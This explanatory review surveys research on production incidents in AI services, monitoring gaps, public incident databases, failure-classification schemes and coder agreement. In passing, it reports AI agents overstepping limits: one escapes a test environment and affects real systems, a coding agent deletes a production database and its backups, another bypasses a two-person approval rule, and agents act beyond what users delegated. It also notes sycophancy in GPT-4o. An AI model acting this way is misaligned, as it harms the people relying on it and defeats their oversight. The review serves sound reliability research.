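Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incident records that Microsoft's staff kept between June 2020 and February 2024. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied another set of Microsoft records, covering the systems that run models and return their answers. Paul and Nandy combined company records with public reports from open-source projects, and Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, used only public sources.

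| Study | Incidents | How they entered the set | Failures that monitoring did not catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Hundreds of thousands, exact number withheld | Closed cases linked to generative AI | People reported 38.3% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 | All cases at two high severity levels, April to June 2025 | 26% not detected automatically |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 | Several AI components, a known cause, and visible harm or a call to an engineer | 51% silent |
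| Bajaj | 36 | Court papers, regulators' files, post-mortems, research and press | 53% silent |

Chen and colleagues have by far the most data and the only direct comparison with ordinary software. People reported 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services, about a third of the share for generative AI. Automatic alarms were also wrong more often for generative AI (11.0% of cases) than for the other services (3.8%). The researchers suggest immaturity as an explanation. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or in preview, and many teams had adapted monitors from other kinds of software. The records end in early 2024, so monitoring may have improved since.

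Diagnosis was also slower, and engineers took 72% longer on average to bring a generative-AI incident under control than an incident in another service. A single symptom can have many causes. Gibberish in an answer, for example, may come from a worn-out processor, a wrong setting, a programming error or a customer's misuse. In the severe cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely, programming errors caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They often returned to an earlier version, adjusted a setting or improvised a fix, because a proper repair takes longer.

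Most of those severe cases were obvious failures. Half involved slow or failing services, and another 36% involved failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned a result without an error, but the content was poor or a filter had wrongly allowed or blocked material.

Ranganathan and colleagues included every incident above their severity threshold, which makes their sample easier to interpret. About 60% arose in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and calculates its answers, mostly because requests took too long or the machines ran out of capacity. Infrastructure caused another 20%, faulty model settings 16%, and operational problems such as badly set alarms 4%. In 48% of incidents, staff only monitored the problem until it passed. However, the study lists an error code for all 156 incidents, so a service that returned wrong answers while reporting success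 would probably not have been included. The 74% rate of automatic detection therefore applies to failures that are relatively easy to detect.

Paul and Nandy found that silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times as long as the 12-minute average for crashes. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from open-source projects, many involving two popular toolkits, and the other 53 came from a small number of companies. The exact averages may be different in a hospital or bank, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

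Bajaj's figure of 53% is 19 of 36 incidents, and it excludes 14 invented composite incidents that are also in the dataset. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 37% to 68%. They are far from random, because court papers and news reports over-represent dramatic harm. Some of the cases also fit the subject poorly. The Horizon accounting system at Britain's Post Office, which led to wrongful prosecutions, was not an AI model. In another case, a New York lawyer filed a brief with invented citations from ChatGPT, which no company monitor could have checked before he filed them. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone, and a second expert labelled 20 of them for comparison.

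None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, and their median detection time was two hours. All five failures of testing or measurement were silent and took a median of 30 days to detect. These groups are tiny, but the pattern fits the other evidence, because a server that stops responding triggers standard alarms and a flawed test does not.

The close agreement between 51% and 53% is therefore mostly coincidence. All four sets also share a bias that a larger sample would not remove, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed. If 100 crashes and 100 silent failures occur, and staff notice every crash but only 60 of the silent failures, then silent failures will make up 37.5% of the recorded incidents (60 of 160) instead of the true 50%. Average detection times also leave out failures that nobody has found yet, which may have lasted longest.

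### What companies monitor and what they overlook

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 research papers, company articles and tool descriptions, and divides a system into five layers. The table lists some of what monitors can measure in each layer, with a failure from the cases above that would show up there.

| Layer | What monitors can measure | A failure that would show up |
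|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Missing, outdated or inconsistent records | An index built with the wrong embedding model |
| Model output | Accuracy, relevance, harmful content, speed | Thai characters in an English answer |
| Steps taken by an agent | Repeated or invalid uses of tools, unfinished tasks | Reasoning deleted at every turn |
| Servers | Load, availability, hardware faults | Too much traffic on too few machines |
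| Application | Users' success, satisfaction and harm | Flattery that leads someone to a bad decision |

Monitoring focuses on the model's output, and no source in the review covers the whole system. This makes diagnosis harder, because a fault in one layer often becomes visible in another. Someone who looks only at the final answer of a document service cannot tell whether the search found the wrong pages or the model misread the right ones. Checking only the final answer can also miss an unsafe action that an agent took before reaching a correct answer. Naveed and colleagues also found that detection is mostly automated, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and deciding how to respond.

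Bajaj distinguishes failures that a company could detect by monitoring signals it already has from those that require a new kind of measurement. Most of the failures in use that Bajaj studied are of the first kind. For example, OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy before the release, and the company with the faulty index could have tracked similarity scores. Finding out whether a chatbot's advice made someone's life worse is much harder, because the company seldom learns what the person did next. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some harms are so diffuse that providers may learn of them only from the people affected.

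More monitors also mean more false alarms. One Microsoft monitor that Chen and colleagues describe reports an incident if more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Lowering that threshold would cause more false alarms, as it does with a sepsis alert.

Paul and Nandy built a system with six components, including a document search, a language model and a set of tools, and tested several safeguards by deliberately introducing 23 kinds of fault, with 100 trials of each. Quality gates, which check the output of one component before the next one uses it, caught 73% of silent failures. Circuit breakers, which stop sending requests to a component after repeated errors, reduced the average spread of a fault from 3.8 components to 0.4. Giving each component its own memory and capacity reduced the share of simultaneous requests affected from 78% to 28%.

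Combining at least three safeguards shortened the average recovery from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. But the comparison system did not even retry failed requests after a pause, which is standard practice, so the gain over a well-run service would probably be smaller. The researchers also knew which faults were coming and chose safeguards to match them. A gate that checks similarity scores is likely to work well against a faulty index but may do nothing about a fault that nobody has listed. Quality gates also added a median delay of 120 milliseconds per request in these tests. For services where that delay is too long, Paul and Nandy suggest running the checks in the background, which would alert engineers but let the bad answer through.

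Evidence that monitoring works in live services is scarce. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use. For generative AI, much of the evidence consists of vendors' claims, so a company that buys a monitor for its chatbot often has little independent evidence that it works.

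## Public incident collections and how reliably failures can be classified

Outsiders learn about most AI failures from news stories, lawsuits and regulators' announcements. Three public collections gather these reports, and researchers use them to study failures across many sectors.

### How the collections find their cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from the public and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also takes public submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor follows established news media.

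The collections also use different definitions of an incident. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the AIID includes alleged "near harm", and AIAAIC includes public events that could have caused harm. The OECD requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If a pharmacist catches a dangerous dose that a chatbot recommended, the case fits the AIID's definition but probably not the OECD's. There is also no settled rule for counting repeated failures, so Robodebt could count as one incident or more than 400,000.

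The collections overlap little. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in the AIID on 17 June 2026. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, it found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AIID, with only six in both. Searching AIAAIC alone would have missed 10 of the 30 incidents, and searching the AIID alone would have missed 14.

### What the press leaves out

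Journalists mostly report harm that is sudden, visible and alarming. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Sexualised depiction was the main harm to the child in 316 incidents, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualised depiction is more common in children's lives, because dependence develops slowly and in private, and seldom produces an event that a newspaper can report. They also had a category for children who become desensitised, but no incidents were assigned to it.

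The press rarely reports failures that staff catch before anyone is hurt, and the sources are mostly in English. All the accounts in the child study come from journalists, litigants, regulators or companies, and none from a child.

Even a well-reported incident may lack the facts an investigator needs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID records how much an AI agent could do on its own, how many steps it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Researchers often have only one article to work from. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) study how organisations responded to incidents, using one media story for each of 9,705 entries from the three collections. They note that a reported response may be only a promise.

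### Why the number of incidents is not a failure rate

The number of incidents in a collection depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × failure rate × share of failures reported

Two products can have the same number of incidents in a collection but very different failure rates. Suppose people used one product a million times, it failed 1% of the time, and the press reported 1% of the failures. People used the other 10 million times, it failed 0.01% of the time, and the press reported 10% of the failures. The first product failed 10,000 times and the second 1,000 times, but the collection would have 100 incidents for each. For the same reason, the steep rise in child-related incidents after 2022 could reflect more use, more failures per use, more press interest or all three.

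Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the amount of use is known, because companies that test them on California's roads report their mileage. They also report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed the reports from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times as high, at 0.593 against Waymo's 0.083.

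Mileage data also let researchers test for improvement. Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%. Waymo's fell by 2%, which could easily be chance after accounting for how unevenly the events were spread. Disengagements are an imperfect measure of danger because they aren't crashes, and the count misses cases where a car drives badly but nobody takes over. Public incident collections lack even this much information about how much the systems are used. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident stories to identify causes and say that such stories "cannot estimate rates".

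### Three ways to sort failures

If the collections cannot show how often AI fails, they may still show how it fails. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, object that even critics of AI tend to assume that it works. To show how often that assumption is wrong, they started with more than 800 AIAAIC cases and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021. In each of these, someone had described the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and the reported harm came from its failure. The team tagged each case with the element or cause that had failed, then met between rounds to revise, merge and group the tags. They ended up with four groups:

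- *Impossible tasks.* Some tasks make no sense, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others need data that nobody has. Raji and colleagues put predictive policing here, because no accurate record exists of when and where crimes happen.
- *Engineering failures.* These include poor design, poor implementation and missing safety features. Users of one smoke and carbon monoxide detector could silence it with a wave, which meant that they could also silence it by accident.
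- *Post-deployment failures.* Conditions change, someone attacks the system, or people use it in ways its designers did not expect. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches.
- *Communication failures.* Sellers make false or misleading claims. The start-up ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

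The team illustrated each type with well-known cases from the press and academic literature. Their description of the method includes no measure of agreement between coders, so it is hard to know whether another team would have sorted the 283 cases the same way. For example, they class Idaho's care-budget formula as an implementation failure because its makers used corrupt data, but it could also count as distribution shift because the surviving records under-represented one region.

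The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme deals with doubt more openly. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for the AIID, where outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident. An annotator works in this order:

1. Record what the system was for, such as translation. The reports nearly always say.
2. Look up earlier incidents with the same goal.
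3. Use those incidents and expert knowledge to work out how the system was probably built.
4. Infer the technical causes of the failure, such as concept drift.
5. Mark each label "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in the reports and explain the choice.

In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 51% of the labels as only "potential". That figure includes the labels for goals, which are easy to assign. If all the goal labels were "known", about 61% of the labels for methods and causes were "potential". Annotators also listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, which may mean that the incidents had many causes or that the annotators couldn't narrow them down.

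Early guesses about a failure's cause can influence later ones. If an annotator marks biased training data as a potential cause of one translation failure, the next annotator sees that label when she looks up similar cases. After ten such incidents, biased data may look like an established pattern even though nobody has examined any of the systems. Marking a cause as "potential" limits this risk only if people who later count the labels take that mark into account.

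Pan and colleagues' scheme is for engineers who have access to the system. It adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established method in which engineers list how a product could fail, why, how they would notice and what they could do. The scheme has 12 failure modes, including distribution shift and unsafe actions by an agent. New users, sensors or policies can cause distribution shift. Its warning signals include more errors on a fixed set of test cases, and the controls include re-evaluation and more cautious handling of cases. Vague instructions and excessive permissions can cause unsafe actions by an agent. An attempt to delete something important is a warning signal, and the controls are narrower permissions, human confirmation and a way to reverse the action.

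They also place failures at four levels, namely technical components, the agent's working loop, the agent's conduct, and the surrounding network and governance. One event can involve all four. In their example from cybersecurity tests, an agent finds a way out of its test environment, continues past the intended boundary and affects real systems, while the people running the test oversee it poorly.

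| Failure | Raji and colleagues | Goals, Methods and Failures | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification mismatch | Design failures, and some practically impossible tasks | Causes in design or specification | No mode of its own, though a mismatched objective can cause overconfidence |
| Distribution shift | Robustness issues | Concept drift, distributional bias | Distribution or concept drift |
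| Missing feedback | Partly under missing safety features, such as a lack of working appeals | No clear place | Monitoring and incident reporting, as controls |
| Application error | Implementation failures, unanticipated interactions | Causes in engineering or construction, with no clear place for context errors | Tool failures, and unsafe actions due to excessive permissions |
| Outside the four | Conceptually impossible tasks, attacks, false claims | Goals and methods, which describe the system | Attacks, and information lost between several agents |

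Missing feedback fits the classification schemes worst, because it usually explains why a failure lasted, while the schemes mainly classify what first went wrong. Press reports make it even harder to identify, because they tend to start when somebody noticed the failure.

False claims are hard to classify for a different reason. ScaleFactor's customers did not get the AI they paid for, so there was hardly a system to diagnose. In other cases, a misleading claim can lead to a context error. Amazon responded to criticism of its facial recognition product by saying that police should require 95% or 99% confidence for a match. Raji and colleagues report that Amazon had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and that at least one police client said it did not know it needed to change the setting.

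### How often coders agree

A scheme is of limited use if two careful people put the same incident in different categories. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is similar. By its author's convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones.

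For each incident in the child study, two coders independently chose the one failure mode most directly involved in the harm. On a random sample of 150 incidents, alpha was 0.67 before the coders discussed their disagreements. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about failure modes provisional. Given how common each mode was, an alpha of 0.67 implies that the coders chose the same mode about 73% of the time.

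Studies of engineering records report higher figures.

| Study | Material | Failure categories | Incidents checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Mostly press and legal reports | At least 11, one per incident | 150 | 0.67, before discussion |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Microsoft's logs and post-mortems | 4, one per incident | 31 | 0.89, after a trial round and revised rules |
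| Paul and Nandy | Company and open-source records | 23 | 150 | 0.84, after two rounds of reconciliation |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Press reports in two collections | 12, several allowed | 139 | 0.74 to 0.93, after more than 16 rounds of revision |

Access to causes may explain the gap. Paul and Nandy accepted only incidents with a documented root cause, and Ranganathan and colleagues could read the logs and ask the engineers. Their coders mostly categorized causes that somebody had already found, while people working from a news story often had to infer the cause.

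But better access would not have settled many of the disagreements in the child study. Agreement was lowest on whether a case violated social norms or broke the rules of governance, and on whether a use was improper or malicious. In 2023, for example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers class this as a violation of norms, but someone could reasonably call it a governance failure, even after reading the company's server logs.

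A longer list of categories gives coders more boundaries to argue about, but the number of categories explains less of the difference in agreement than one might expect. Microsoft's coders had only four categories, one of which contained about 60% of the incidents, so they would have agreed 43% of the time by chance, compared with about 18% in the child study. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the same raw agreement produces a lower kappa with the shorter list. If Microsoft's coders had agreed on 73% of incidents, their kappa would have been only about 0.53. Paul and Nandy's result also shows that coders can reach high agreement with 23 categories, at least after discussion.

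Agreement figures depend heavily on procedure, so Paul and Nandy's 0.84 is not comparable with a figure calculated before any discussion. Ranganathan and colleagues first had two people label about a fifth of the incidents, then used the disagreements to improve the rules. If an incident had several causes, coders chose the one that appeared earliest in the summary. This makes labels more consistent, but the cause an engineer wrote down first isn't necessarily the one that mattered more. The sample was also small. A kappa of 0.89 corresponds to agreement on about 29 of 31 incidents, and one more disagreement would have lowered it to about 0.83.

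The agent study is the best evidence that coders can agree when working from press reports. Its coders answered a separate yes-or-no question for each failure mode, so they never had to choose between two that both applied. The questions also concerned things a journalist can observe, such as whether a user could stop the agent, rather than faults inside the software. Procedure and question wording therefore seem to explain more of the difference in agreement between studies than the number of categories does. The effect of access to internal files is harder to separate, because the engineering teams also discussed more or had clearer rules. None of these studies tested that effect directly by giving coders the press story for some incidents and the internal file for others.

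Coders can agree on a label that is wrong or that leaves out the cause of the failure. Bajaj and a second expert agreed on all 20 incidents they both labelled, a kappa of 1.00. Two of these incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented. Both coders recognised this as the mechanism, but they labelled the cases by their legal consequences. Similarly, two outsiders who read the complaints about Claude in August 2025 might have agreed that the model had got worse, when the faults were in the servers and related software.

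Moderate agreement between coders can still support some conclusions. In the child study, the coders' two most common confusions were each between categories in the same broader family of failures. Violations of norms (398 incidents) and failures of governance (227) both belong to the family that covers how organisations deploy and oversee a system. That family accounts for 779 incidents, while technical failures of the model account for 196. The gap between those two totals is more reliable than the split between norms and governance, though it reflects only what the press reported.

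Recording only one failure per incident also loses information. An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues consider the detector's error ordinary and blame the severity on the school's procedure, which sent armed police before anyone had confirmed the alarm. But they code the incident only as a reliability failure of the system, so their count leaves out the problem with the procedure.

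### What users of AI agents could see, stop and undo

Wang, Zhu and colleagues avoid that problem by letting an incident have several failure modes. They searched AIAAIC and the AIID for incidents involving AI agents, checked each against its sources and kept 695 in which something went wrong between the agent and the people around it. To check for missed incidents, they also screened 280 of the 2,775 records the search had left out and found 23 that qualified, none of which required a new category. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or a quarter of all qualifying incidents.

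The most common failure modes were an agent going beyond what the user thought she had delegated (261 incidents), information of unclear origin (224) and errors that nobody noticed before they affected something else (152). A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The coding tool Lovable wrote a reversed login check that blocked the people it should have admitted, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. This case combines an implementation error with missing feedback.

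They also recorded whether a person took part in each step (453 incidents) or the agent worked largely alone (242). All 12 modes occurred in both groups, but the consequences often differed. A user can still reject a mistake when an agent only writes text, but a coding agent working alone deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Of the 60 incidents in which people had no useful chance to intervene, 54 involved agents working largely alone.

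Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that failures depend on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as on the model, and that the same model can fail differently if it must ask permission before acting. This is plausible, but the incident counts are weak evidence for it. The incidents span a decade, and most of those involving highly autonomous agents are recent, so their differences from the other incidents may also reflect newer products and changing press interest. Requiring approval also doesn't always prevent failures. An Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's permissions, bypassed a rule that required two people to approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours.

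### One sepsis score, several diagnoses

Even experts who know the same facts can classify a failure differently. Raji and colleagues list the first version of Epic's sepsis score under implementation failures, because its poor results at the University of Michigan suggested too little testing before release. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues use the same results as an example of the limits of prediction. Medical researchers blame the score's reliance on antibiotic orders, its use of billing codes as labels and its poor transfer to new hospitals.

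These explanations can all be partly true, but each would require a different remedy. If the problem was too little testing, Epic should have tested the score at more hospitals. If the labels were wrong, more testing against the same labels would not have revealed the problem. If nobody can predict sepsis well, hospitals should stop relying on such scores.

Version 2 was more accurate, so the first version's poor performance cannot be entirely due to a fundamental limit to prediction. Such a limit may still exist, since most of version 2's alerts are false. Epic and its customers did not discover the problems with labels and transfer sooner because there was too little testing.

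### Should such systems be illegitimate by default?

Wang and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their cases. They examine what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a person's future and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight consequential systems for close study. These systems inform decisions about bail, child-abuse investigations, hiring, help for students, loans, suicide checks, extra medical care and life insurance. The paper describes seven flaws:

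1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target may differ from the construct.
3. The training data may not match the people the system meets.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
5. Accuracy can differ between groups in ways that a technical fix does not cure.
6. A proper way to challenge decisions takes staff time, which reduces the promised savings. The maker of one life-insurance tool advertises that people review fewer than 5% of applications.
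7. People respond to the system. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, which would have weakened their incentive to protect their kidneys.

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for each of the 56 combinations of flaw and system. They argue that the flaws are inherent in this way of making decisions and that redesign cannot easily remove them. They therefore consider any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. They say that civil society currently has to prove that a system does harm.

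One reply is that alternatives to prediction must face the same test. A judge who decides on bail without a score also has to guess what a defendant will do, may treat groups differently and rarely learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Wang and colleagues summarise an argument by Johnson and Zhang, who favour prediction over the usual written rules for allocating public help. They argue that officials often start with a vague goal such as helping the deserving, pick criteria that seem relevant, turn income into a yes-or-no category and never check whether the policy works. Interest groups can also get their favoured category added.

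Wang and colleagues answer that these faults are avoidable. Officials could test their rules, and simple formulas worked out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. Rules can also have advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. A minimum driving age is crude, but teenagers know when they will reach it. In the paper's imaginary state, which uses risk scores for young drivers instead, parents can no longer plan when to buy a car, and families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores.

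The 56 findings are less decisive than they look, because the eight systems are not a representative sample and partial evidence often reflects a developer's secrecy or a lack of research. One could probably fill in a similar table for human caseworkers. Fixed rules have also done great harm. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system applied human-written rules, so they fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition.

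Requiring developers to justify a new system is still reasonable, since they and their customers hold the records needed to test it, while the people subject to its decisions usually do not. But the test must compare the system, on similar cases, with whatever the organisation would otherwise use. If an agency rejects a model that fails the test, it still has to decide those cases, perhaps using a rule or a caseworker that nobody has tested.
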